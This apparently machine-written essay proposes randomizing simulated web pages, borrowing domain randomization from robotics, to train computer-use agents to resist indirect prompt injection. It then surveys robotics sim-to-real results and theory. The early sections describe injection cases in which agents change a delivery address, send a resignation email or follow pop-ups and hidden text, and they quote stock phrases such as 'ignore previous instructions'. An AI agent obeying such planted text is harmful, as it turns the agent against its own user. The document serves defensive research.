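# Domain randomization from robotics as a model for randomizing web pages in agent safety training

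## Web agents, planted instructions and training on simulated pages

Domain randomization is a training method from robotics in which engineers randomly vary a simulator so that the real world falls within the range of variation the robot has seen in training. Engineers can also simulate and vary web pages, so the method may help solve a security problem in computer-use agents, which are AI models that carry out a user's task by reading screens or page code and by clicking and typing. These agents read pages written by strangers, some of whom plant instructions in them. Developers already train agents on simulated pages to disregard such instructions. The proposal is to randomize the fonts and layout of those pages and the position of the planted instruction.

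### How a computer-use agent works

A user types a task, such as reordering the coffee filters from last month, and the agent runs a loop to carry it out. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a security paper on browser agents, describes this loop as alternating between observing and acting. Software captures the current page and passes it to the model with the task. The model picks a target on the page and an interaction, the browser performs the interaction, and the software captures the resulting page. The loop ends when the task is complete, the agent can make no further progress, or the agent decides to stop.

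Depending on the agent, the model may receive a web page as a screenshot, the DOM (document object model) or the accessibility tree. The DOM is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code, including parts it never draws. The accessibility tree is a reduced version made for screen readers, which lists each button, link and field by its role and name. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, includes a sample of the text that a browser agent reads. The sample is a numbered list in which item 2 is a search box, item 6 is a button for the help centre and item 9 is a button showing three notifications.

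Many agents receive both text and a screenshot. In the experiments of *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web agents, the model receives the task, the page address, its previous action, the accessibility tree with numbered elements, and a screenshot of the visible part of the page. At each step, it replies with a short command, such as clicking a numbered element or typing text into one. The agents in *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of training environments, receive only raw screenshots and give the coordinates of each click. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes one agent of each kind, a desktop agent that uses only screenshots and a web agent that also uses information derived from the DOM.

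The input format affects security because text that the browser does not draw is missing from a screenshot but may well be in the page code.

### What an injection is

Suppose someone posts a review on the page for the coffee filters saying that shopping assistants must change the account's delivery address before placing any order. A human shopper would ignore it. The model receives the review in the same input as the user's request, the price and the "Add to basket" button, and if it treats the sentence as part of its task, it opens the account settings and changes the address. The review contains an indirect prompt injection (or simply "injection"), which is an instruction that a third party places in page content to divert the agent from the user's task.

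OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which text in a comment or review on a holiday listing leads an agent to recommend the wrong listing or give away credit card details. Agents that can do more can also cause more damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud as possible harms. It also reports a test in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

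An agent cannot protect itself by ignoring the page, because it needs the price, the stock level, the delivery date and the button that completes the order. Much legitimate page text is also phrased as instructions, such as "enter your postcode", "accept the terms to continue" or "sign in again". The agent has to follow these and refuse an instruction planted in a review, but it cannot tell them apart by the form of the sentences. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to developers putting trusted instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable boundary between the two.

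*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, resisted most hand-written injections on short tasks. Attacks meant to make the agent stop work succeeded 36.7% of the time, mainly through a pop-up notice that the task was already complete. Such an attack can closely resemble genuine page content, since real shops show similar, true notices after every purchase.

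### Attack success rate

Researchers measure the problem by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the injection asks. In a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time. The organisers counted an attempt as successful only if the agent also concealed the action from the user, so a looser rule would probably have produced a higher rate.

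Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat, citing the test results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would pass 80% within ten attempts. The much slower rise suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some test scenarios and hardly ever in others, a difference that an average over scenarios doesn't show.

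Attack success rates on browser tests have since fallen steeply. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's figure of 0% across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5. Saban found no successes in 140 multi-step episodes against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while earlier papers had reported rates of 42–98% on older models. With 140 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, and the attacks were hand-written imitations of published ones, whose optimized wording the original researchers had mostly not released. Outside the browser, some attacks succeeded every time against Sonnet 4.6 when the injection was in a skill file, a document of instructions that a coding agent loads. Saban concludes that the resistance is specific to the setting that developers had trained hardest.

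An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it is incompetent. In one of Saban's runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of 20 injections, but it completed only one of 20 tasks without an attack. Careful studies therefore report the benign success rate, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes, next to the attack success rate.

### Two kinds of training

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, using a set of examples. A labelled example pairs an input, such as the task and the page with the planted review, with the right response, such as a click on "Add to basket". Each adjustment makes the right response slightly more probable for that input. Developers can also use preference pairs, which hold two responses to the same input with one marked as better. In this case, the better response would continue with the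 order and the worse one would open the address settings. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. With either kind of data, the model usually learns from recorded steps rather than from the results of its own actions.

Reinforcement learning trains a web agent by having it attempt whole tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of computer-use agents, defines a task as (E, s₀, p, V), where E is an interactive environment, s₀ is its initial state, p is an instruction in ordinary language, and V is a verification function. The same four parts can be used for training. The agent starts from s₀ and acts until it stops or reaches a limit, then V, typically a program, checks the outcome and returns a score. The training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable, so nobody has to write down the correct clicks.

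The design of V determines what the agent learns. In the coffee filter task, V should check that the order exists and that the delivery address has not changed. It needs both checks because an agent that does nothing would pass the address check, and an agent that orders the filters but also obeys the injection would pass the order check.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it described planting injections in simulated web content during training and rewarding the model for identifying them and refusing to comply. Against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment, the model without added safeguards had an attack success rate of 8.0%, compared with 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of this training. Anthropic did not describe how the simulated pages varied.

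### Why the pages are simulated

Both kinds of training could in principle use real websites, but this is impractical for reinforcement learning, which relies on the agent making mistakes. An agent learning to resist the planted review will at first sometimes obey it, and on a live shop each lapse would change a real customer's address. The trainers would also have to plant their injections in other people's sites.

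Live pages change as well. Khodayari and colleagues collected pages with injections from an October 2025 web archive and loaded the live versions in January 2026. About 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared because listings had expired, forms had changed or content had been deleted. When a page changes, a training task that uses it no longer has a reliable correct answer. This can happen even with a private copy. Saban had to exclude two apparent attack successes because the bank balance used as the correct answer had changed during the experiment.

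Developers therefore build their own sites, reset them to a known state before each attempt and insert the injections themselves. Saban's test environment has eight sites, including a shop, a bank, a forum and an email service. Its software can add an injection as hidden text, visible text, help text or a pop-up, or by rewriting the page's elements. For training at scale, the equivalent tool is a page generator, a program that produces simulated pages and whose settings its operators can randomize. The pages cost little to produce, but they reflect the developer's idea of the web, which may differ from the real web.

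### What injections on the public web look like

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for stock phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the company's Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place in its document, and checked the remainder by hand. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection. The real cases included pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, promotion of the site owner's business and attempts to keep AI readers away. A few were meant to steal data, and several would have deleted the files on the user's machine. Google judged the deletion commands unlikely to succeed and saw little sign of the advanced techniques described in published research.

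The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

The security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* in the same week. It describes ten cases from a targeted hunt, so it cannot show how common such pages are. Four of the injections were in code comments, four were in text that the page's styling hid from human readers, one was in metadata and one was in plain view. The most worrying gave a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for completing the transfer. Sewani thinks the reuse of templates across sites suggests organised tooling, but according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

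The academic scan by Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,400 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Site operators had placed most of the injections on their own sites, often to repel or detect scrapers, so the repetition may come from webmasters copying the same snippets rather than from attackers sharing a toolkit. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so an agent working from screenshots alone would not see them. Of the 236 that a human visitor could see, 69% were at the top left of the page.

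When the team gave 100 of these injections to 13 models in a summarization task, the models complied in 3.9% of runs on plain text and 1.1% of runs on page code. The rate for page code is lower partly because some models failed on the longer input, but the code also contains a clue that plain text lacks, since it shows that a passage is hidden.

All of these scans searched for known phrases, so they are biased toward finding attacks that use them. OpenAI describes a 2025 injection, reported by outside security researchers, that was written as plausible office correspondence and worked in 50% of tests. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack until it works, has no reason to keep to the common templates.

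A developer who copied the public web into a training set would therefore get a narrow sample of planted instructions, heavy on the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and on hidden text. An agent could learn to avoid those surface features and still obey a polite instruction in a review in the middle of a product page. Randomizing the pages is meant to prevent this by making fonts, layouts and positions useless as clues. The remaining question is whether this variation in training makes agents more resistant on real pages.

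## What domain randomization is and what it achieved in robotics

Roboticists use simulators for much the same reason as the developers of web agents, since a robot that learns by trial and error drops objects and crashes many times. The difficulty comes when engineers move the trained policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action, onto a real machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by exploiting the simulator's errors.

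The resulting loss in performance is the sim-to-real gap. It equals |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J_sim(π) and J_real(π) are the expected total rewards of a policy π in the simulator and in the real environment. Engineers can shrink the gap by making the simulator more accurate. They can also accept an inaccurate simulator and train a policy that works despite the differences, which is the idea behind domain randomization.

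### How the method works

A simulator has many settings, such as the colour of a table, the brightness of a lamp or the weight of an object. In ordinary training, engineers fix these at their best guess. With domain randomization, they choose a range for each setting, draw new values at random for each attempt, and train a single policy on all the resulting versions of the simulator. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, write the goal as finding the policy π that maximizes

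E_{μ∼ρ} [ E_{τ∼p(τ|π,μ)} [ Σₜ rₜ ] ]

Here μ is a complete set of values for the settings, ρ is the distribution from which training draws μ, τ is one attempt by the policy in the version of the simulator that μ defines, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The inner average is the policy's expected score in one version, and the outer average runs over all versions.

This formula doesn't include the real world, so engineers rely on the real settings falling within the support of ρ, the set of cases that training can produce. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes the hope that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world will look to the model like "just another variation".

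System identification, the main alternative, means tuning the simulator to match one particular machine. In a typical example from *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a project on robot hands, engineers moved each joint of an arm and hand with wave-shaped commands and recorded the motion. They then replayed the commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of each simulated joint until the two motions matched. The result is one best estimate of μ, whereas domain randomization keeps a range. Tobin and colleagues consider the process slow and error-prone. It also cannot correct for effects that the simulator leaves out, such as wear or the slack between gears.

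Domain adaptation uses data from the real environment to adjust the model. Engineers might retrain it on real images or teach it to represent simulated and real images alike. Domain randomization in its basic form uses no real data in training, although engineers usually need to know something about the real environment to choose sensible ranges for the randomized properties.

Ordinary data augmentation also adds variety, but it does so by altering finished images, for instance with crops, colour shifts or speckle. Randomizing a simulator changes the scene before the software draws it, so moving the lamp moves every shadow, and moving the camera shows a different side of the object. The simulator also supplies the correct answer for each new scene, and it can vary physical properties that image edits can't change, such as an object's weight.

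### Finding objects on a table

Tobin and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, popularized the method for vision by training neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. They trained a separate detector for each of eight geometric shapes, including a cone, a cube and a pyramid. All the training images came from a simulator whose renderer was not designed for realism.

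For each image, the team randomized the positions of the objects and added up to ten distractors, objects that the detector had to ignore. They varied the number of lights, their positions and directions, and the highlights they produced. They also moved the simulated camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6°) in each direction, changed its field of view by up to 5%, and added varying amounts of random noise to the images. They kept the height of the table fixed because a single uncalibrated camera cannot easily distinguish a small object nearby from a large one further away.

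The textures were deliberately unrealistic. Every surface, including the floor, the background, the robot and the target object, received a random plain colour, a gradient between two random colours or a checked pattern of two random colours. The target's colour therefore carried no information about its location or identity. This made colour a nuisance variable, a property of the input that varies but should not change the correct action. A detector had to rely on shape and size because it could not use colour as a shortcut, meaning a surface cue that predicts the right answer in training but fails elsewhere.

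The engineers varied the camera much less than the textures. They centred its range on a viewpoint that roughly matched the real webcam's, so they used some knowledge of the real set-up even though they trained on no real images.

The team tested the detectors on 480 real photographs, 60 for each shape. In a third of them the object was alone on the table, in a third it had distractors around it, and in the rest another object also partly hid it. The team did not control the lighting or clear away the tape and wires on the floor. The average error was about 1.5 cm, comparable to that of traditional methods that used higher-resolution images. On simulated images the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so a sim-to-real gap remained, but it was small enough for the robot to pick things up. Using two of the most accurate detectors, a robot arm grasped the target in 38 of 40 attempts in increasingly cluttered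 scenes. With a detector trained to find a tin of Spam among geometric shapes, it succeeded in nine of ten attempts when the distractors were groceries the detector had never seen.

### Which kinds of variation mattered

Tobin and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to measure how much each contributes. The table gives the average error in centimetres on real photographs for detectors trained on 20,000 images each.

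| Training images | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomization | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera not randomized | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Removing the image noise from training made almost no difference to the detector's error, and keeping the camera in one position increased it moderately. Leaving out the distractors quadrupled the error in cluttered scenes, presumably because the detector had not been trained to tell its target from other objects. Randomizing the textures, lights and camera positions did not make up for the missing distractors. When the object was alone, the same detector was almost as accurate as the one trained with full randomization, so testing only on uncluttered tables would not have revealed the problem.

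The number of textures also mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the team used fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene. With 1,000 texturings, 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 images. New arrangements of objects in the extra images added little without new textures.

These results suggest that the kind of variation matters more than the amount, as long as there is enough of each important kind. A page generator with thousands of fonts could have the same weakness as the detector trained without distractors if the differences that matter on real sites are not in the fonts.

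### Flying a drone through corridors

Sadeghi and Levine (2016) had already randomized a simulator's appearance for flight in *CAD2RL*, which trained a drone to avoid collisions indoors using images from a single ordinary camera. They built 12 corridors in 3D modelling software, used nine for training, and varied the furniture, the lighting and the wall textures, which included wood, metal, carpet and stone. The network learned to estimate how likely each of 1,681 possible flight directions was to lead to a collision. In simulation, the researchers could try every direction from the same starting point, including those that ended in a crash.

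They then flew the drone in two university buildings. In one, it collided six times over 164 metres, compared with 13 times over 162 metres for a simpler controller. In the other, which had a narrower corridor and glossy walls, it collided four times over 55 metres, compared with seven times over 53 metres. These flights show that a policy trained without real images can work in the real world, but they do not measure the benefit of randomization, because both controllers were trained in the same simulator. The difference was that the simpler one had learned to predict only whether the next metre was clear.

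A separate test on still images isolates the effect of randomization better. Sadeghi and Levine collected 620 real images with depth measurements from corridors in the two test buildings and used them to measure how well networks could mark free space. They trained the same network on four sets of images of equal size. Two sets had fixed textures and lighting, one with three corridors and one with all nine. The third came from a realistic 3D scan of one of the test buildings, and the fourth had randomized textures and lighting in nine corridors. The network trained on randomized images was the most accurate and beat the one trained on the scan by a wide margin. Varied, crude images can therefore be better training material than realistic images of a building used in the test. The result does not show that realism is useless, because the scan did not offer the same variety of layouts.

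The drone also handled some things it had never seen in training, including a staircase and a chair placed in its path. But it crashed into a glass door that reflected the corridor behind the drone. No simulated corridor had contained anything similar.

### Randomizing the physics

A vision system can learn to ignore colours and textures, but a robot must account for physical properties such as weight. A heavier puck needs a different push, so the policy must either learn a way of pushing that works for every weight in the range or estimate the weight from the puck's movement and adjust.

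Peng and colleagues tested both possibilities on a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 physical parameters, many over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter to four times its default, and the damping of each joint from 0.2 to 20 times its default. The simulated puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kg, and the real one weighed about 0.2 kg. Most values stayed constant throughout an attempt, so a policy that remembered earlier steps could infer them, but the delay between actions and the noise in the sensor readings changed at every step. The team did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

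The policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts on the real robot, close to its 91% in simulation. The fairest test of randomization compares two policies without memory, one trained with randomization and one without. The randomized version succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts, while the other failed all ten of its attempts. The difference is large, though there were few attempts. The team also attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed its friction, and the policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time.

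The success rate of the policy with memory fell by very different amounts when training fixed one kind of parameter at a time. It fell from 89% to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, to 48% with fixed puck friction, to 29% with a fixed delay between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise. Noise had hardly mattered in the table-top experiment of Tobin and colleagues, where it only added speckle to images that still showed the object's position clearly. For the arm, it simulated errors in the positions and speeds that the policy used to choose every movement. The same type of randomization can evidently be trivial in one task and essential in another, so engineers have to test it for each task.

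### OpenAI's robot hand

The most ambitious of these early projects combined visual and physical randomization. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn a block in its palm to a series of target orientations. They counted how many targets the hand reached in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or spent more than 80 seconds on one target.

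The team first calibrated the simulator and centred many of the ranges on the measured values. As a result, several ranges were narrower than those for the robot arm. Masses varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times their calibrated values, surface friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times, and the size of the block by only 5% either way. The team also added rough imitations of effects that the simulator did not model, including delayed actions, slack in the joints, small random pushes on the block and tracking markers that briefly stopped updating. For the version that used cameras, they randomized the lighting, materials and camera positions.

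To measure what each group of randomizations contributed, the researchers trained policies with that group left out and ran each policy ten times on the real hand. The policy trained with all the randomizations had a median of 13 consecutive successes. The median fell to 2 without the physics randomizations, to 2 without the added effects, and to 0 with no randomization. Training without the sensor noise reduced the median from 13 to 8.5 when an accurate motion-capture system tracked the block, and from 11.5 to 3.5 when the hand relied on cameras, whose position estimates were less precise. Individual runs varied a great deal, from 1 to 50 successes for the fully randomized policy, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

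Memory was important here too. A policy without it, trained on the same randomized simulations, reached a median of only 3.5. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the policy's memory held enough information to predict, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy had learned to infer properties of its surroundings as it worked, although nobody had trained it to do so directly.

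All this variety made training take much longer. To reach the same level of performance in its own simulator, a policy needed about three years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing time) without randomization and about 100 years (50 hours) with it. The fully randomized policy also still did much worse on the real hand, where its median score was 13, than in simulation, where it was 50, the highest possible. When the team tried a ball instead of a block, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suspected this was partly because they had not randomized any of the settings that govern rolling.

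### Current practice

Domain randomization is still one of the most widely used ways to transfer policies from simulators to robots, but engineers now rarely rely on it alone. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with a role in four-legged walking and in drone racing at the level of human champions. For successful transfer, they recommend starting with a simulation that includes every variable relevant to the task, then reducing the gap between simulation and reality as far as possible. Engineers can do this by measuring the robot, training a second model to correct the simulator's predictions, or choosing sensors that are easier to simulate. Depth cameras, for instance, often transfer better than colour cameras. Randomization is then one way to handle the remaining differences. The last steps are to test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again.

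*AdaDexTrack* first fits the joints of the arm and hand, then randomizes the physics and the observations, with wider ranges for the objects that the hand will hold. Other projects combine randomization with domain adaptation, as *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) does for inexpensive mobile robots. Some versions of domain randomization widen the ranges automatically or search for difficult settings.

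When engineers can measure the real system accurately, randomization may make the policy worse. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) compared measurement with randomization, using one simulated pendulum as a stand-in for a real robot. They hid its mass and length from the learner and set both far from the values an engineer would assume. Scores in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. A policy trained on the assumed values scored −771. Randomizing mass and length over a wide range that included the true values gave −749, a difference too small to be meaningful. A policy trained only on values estimated from ten measurement runs scored −344. Adding randomization around those estimates never improved the result, and wide randomization clearly harmed it.

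Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. A policy with memory might have done better, because it could have worked out which pendulum it was controlling, but they don't report testing one. They also trained all their policies for the same number of steps, and they acknowledge that wide ranges may need more. OpenAI's hand required a thirty-fold increase in experience, which makes this a serious possibility.

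Rizvi and Tomar also limit their conclusion to cases where the simulator can match the real system exactly once its parameters are correct. Their pendulum had only two unknowns, and the simulator included all the relevant effects. Real robots have friction, slack and delays that are hard to simulate, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more valuable there. The robot hand supports this view, because its policy performed badly without the imitated effects even though the team had calibrated the simulator. Measurement also works best when there is a single machine to measure. A web agent visits many different sites, so there is no single correct set of page settings to estimate.

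Some engineers prefer to include real data in training. *HyperSim* (2026), a project on robotic manipulation, notes that choosing randomization ranges and physical parameters often takes expertise and tedious trial and error. It describes an alternative called co-training, in which a policy learns from a mixture of simulated and real examples. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also lists co-training among the current options and warns that varying a simulator's appearance cannot correct errors in its physics. Even methods that adjust the ranges during training can only vary the parameters engineers chose to randomize, so the survey recommends testing transfer in the real world.

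## The conditions under which randomization transfers

Randomizing the physics made the puck-pushing robot arm succeed where it had failed, but it barely changed the simulated pendulum's score. Theoretical work helps explain the difference. The argument that a policy trained on randomized simulators will work in the real world rests on four premises. The randomized property must not change the correct action (invariance), and the simulator must be able to produce the real environment (coverage). The policy must be able to identify its environment and recover from early mistakes (recoverability). A single policy must be able to do well across the whole range of environments (capacity).

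### Invariance

Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, treat each image as the product of two independent random variables. The relevant part, x, might be an object's position, and the irrelevant part, e, its texture. A network f receives the image o(x, e) and has to predict a label y. Training with domain randomization minimizes the average loss

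E_e [ E_x [ E_{y|x,e} [ ℓ( f(o(x, e)), y ) ] ] ]

where ℓ measures the error on one image. If y does not depend on e, the network gains nothing by using e.

Suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a table, and both are equally common. The table is either red or blue. The images are so blurry that the object's apparent position gives the right answer only 80% of the time. If the simulator chooses the table's colour by a separate coin toss, half of the tables of each colour have the object on the left. Colour then gives no information about the object's position, so the best network relies on apparent position. It scores 80% both in training and in the real world, whatever the colour of the real tables.

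Now suppose the simulator uses a red table in 90% of the scenes with the object on the left and in only 10% of the others. Colour alone now gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the best network follows colour even when the object's apparent position suggests the other answer. That network scores 90% in training but only 50% in a real room where colour and position are unrelated. Both simulators produce equal numbers of red and blue tables, so they vary colour by the same amount, but the better one chooses the colour independently of the answer.

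Rabinovitz and colleagues prove a version of this result for networks that process x and the irrelevant property e separately and then add the results. Some value of e gives the lowest average loss. Because y is independent of e, the network can use that value's contribution as a constant for every input, with e disconnected, and its loss will be no higher. At least one of the best possible networks therefore ignores e, although the proof does not show that training will find such a network.

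The paper's main finding is that random textures can become a clue. In contrastive learning, a network learns without human labels by taking an earlier frame of a video and picking the true later frame from among decoys, which can come from other videos. If each video has its own random texture, the true later frame shares the earlier frame's texture and most decoys do not. The network can then learn to match frames by texture, the property that randomization was supposed to make it ignore. Rabinovitz and colleagues solved this by giving the later frame a new random texture, so that only the physical scene connected the two frames. The learned features were much more robust to changes in appearance.

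Invariance rules out randomizing anything that changes the right answer. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, give the example of a robot that has to reach a red goal. Changing the goal's colour would make the image inconsistent with the reward. They argue that a change is safe if it doesn't alter the task's rewards or dynamics. The change doesn't have to look realistic, but the simulator does have to vary the properties that vary in reality. In the table-top experiment of Tobin and colleagues, transfer was worse when the training scenes left out distractors.

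Even with independent sampling, a network may keep using the irrelevant property. Mozifian and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm on scenes with random colours and textures, and gave some of them an extra objective that encouraged the network to represent equivalent scenes in the same way. On the real arm, two versions with this objective reached the target in eight and seven of ten attempts, and the version without it in five. Ten attempts are too few to establish a difference, but the version without the objective also did worse in simulation on scenes it had not seen. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent trained with ordinary randomization scored very differently in different visual versions of the same task, which suggests that it had learned a separate behaviour for each appearance.

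### Coverage

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models the simulator as a set U of possible environments. These have the same states, actions and rewards, but an action can have different consequences in each. At the start of every attempt, training draws one environment u from a distribution ν over U and keeps it for all H steps, where H is called the horizon. The policy does not know which environment it is in, but it can remember everything it has observed and done. Ideal domain randomization finds the policy with the highest average score, which is also the goal in Peng and colleagues' formula.

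Chen and colleagues write V_u(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment u, and they define the sim-to-real gap as

Gap(π) = max_{π′} V_{u\*}(π′) − V_{u\*}(π)

where u\* is the real environment. They compare the policy with the best possible policy for the real environment, whereas the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues compares a policy's simulated score with its real one. A policy that is equally mediocre in both places has no gap by the survey's definition but a large one by this definition. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the gap cannot exceed H.

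The model assumes that u\* belongs to U, which excludes any real effect that the simulator cannot produce at any setting. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing a simulated walking robot's masses or friction has the same effect as adding some extra torque, or turning force, at its joints. Transfer therefore requires some setting to produce an extra torque equal to the real robot's deviation from the simulator. Simplified motor models leave out several effects, such as the way torque varies with a motor's position, and wider ranges for mass or friction cannot add them. Cha and colleagues instead generated the extra torque with a small neural network, whose weights they drew at random for each attempt. They report that this made a full-sized humanoid more robust than standard randomization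 did, in simulation and in reality.

Even when U contains the real environment, the policy may do badly there if similar environments are rare in training. Chen and colleagues construct an example with two actions. The safe action always earns ½ per step. The risky action earns 1 per step in the real environment and less than ¼ in every other. For a horizon of 100 steps, their construction has 405 environments. Trying the risky action even once lowers the reward by more than ¼ in each of the other 404, or more than 101 in total, and can raise it by at most 50 in the real one. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries the risky action, and it earns only half of the possible reward in the real environment.

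Engineers usually draw settings from continuous ranges, so U is infinite. For this case, Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap, and the bound's main term is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. Widening a range can make it possible to draw the real environment, but if the range already included it, further widening usually makes draws close to it rarer.

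One remedy is to fit the distribution to recordings of the real system before training the policy. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) proves that, with enough data, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true settings, provided that the simulator can reproduce the real system and the recordings include situations that reveal the settings. If the simulator cannot reproduce the real system, the method still converges to the distributions that fit the recordings best, but none of them is correct.

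Averaging across simulated environments can also hide safety violations. A policy that must keep the expected damage per attempt below a limit can meet that limit on average by doing very little damage in most environments and exceeding the limit in a few. If the real environment resembles those few, the robot will exceed the limit there too. For this reason, *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on safe transfer, warns that domain randomization does not guarantee safety.

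### Recoverability

Some properties, such as the weight of the puck, affect the correct action, and engineers have to randomize them anyway. The policy then has to discover them as it goes along. Chen and colleagues analyse how much reward it loses in the process. They assume that the policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. For a set of M environments, they obtain these upper bounds, up to a constant factor:

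| Environments in the set | Upper bound on the gap | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Any two differ clearly somewhere | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ | log³ H |
| Some may be almost identical | D √(M³ H log(MH)) | roughly √H |

S is the number of states, and δ measures how clearly the environments differ. Any two environments must have some state and action for which their next-state probabilities differ by at least δ in total.

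The logarithmic bound comes from a simple strategy. The policy first tries actions whose results differ between environments and rules out the environments that do not match what it observes. Then it acts optimally for the one that remains. A wrong identification does more harm in a longer attempt, so the policy needs more evidence, but the amount it needs grows very slowly with H. Fickinger and colleagues later tightened the calculation and reduced the growth from log³ H to log H.

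The proof uses this strategy only for comparison, and nobody programs it into the robot. Suppose the strategy loses at most C in every environment. Ideal domain randomization has the lowest average loss, so its losses over all M environments add up to at most M × C. Its loss in the real environment therefore cannot exceed M × C.

When some environments are almost identical, the policy may never be certain which one it is in. The gap then grows roughly with the square root of H, so an attempt 100 times as long has a gap about ten times as large and about a tenth of the average loss per step. Chen and colleagues also show that no policy can avoid square-root growth in every case.

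Both results depend on memory. A policy without memory reacts to the same observation in the same way in every environment, whatever it has seen before, and in the worst case its gap grows in proportion to H. In the robot experiments, the puck-pushing arm and the robot hand both did better with memory, which is consistent with the theory.

The policy must also be able to act on what it learns. Chen and colleagues describe a task that begins with a choice between M actions. One action leads to a state that gives a reward at every later step, the others lead to states that never give any, and the agent can't leave the state it reaches. The right action depends on the environment, and memory does not help because the agent sees evidence of which action is right only after choosing. With ten actions, even the best policy chooses wrongly nine times out of ten and then receives no reward for the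 rest of the attempt, so its gap grows in proportion to H.

A robot arm that reaches for the wrong place can usually move back and try again, but a drone that hits a wall or a hand that drops its block cannot. Randomization may still work for such tasks if the robot can see the danger in time, as Sadeghi and Levine's drone often could. The theory is discouraging only when a policy must make an irreversible choice before it has enough information.

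The bounds are too loose to predict how well a particular robot will do. With 100 environments, M³ is a million. Since the gap can never exceed H, the square-root bound is uninformative for attempts shorter than about a million steps. The analysis is useful because it shows which assumptions matter. Later theory is narrower in some respects. For example, *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a result, limited to linear systems, on how efficiently domain randomization uses data.

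### Capacity

Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the policy with the best average performance, which becomes harder as the range widens. According to *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), the range has to be wide enough to include experience similar to the target robot's, but narrow enough for a model of limited size to learn all of it.

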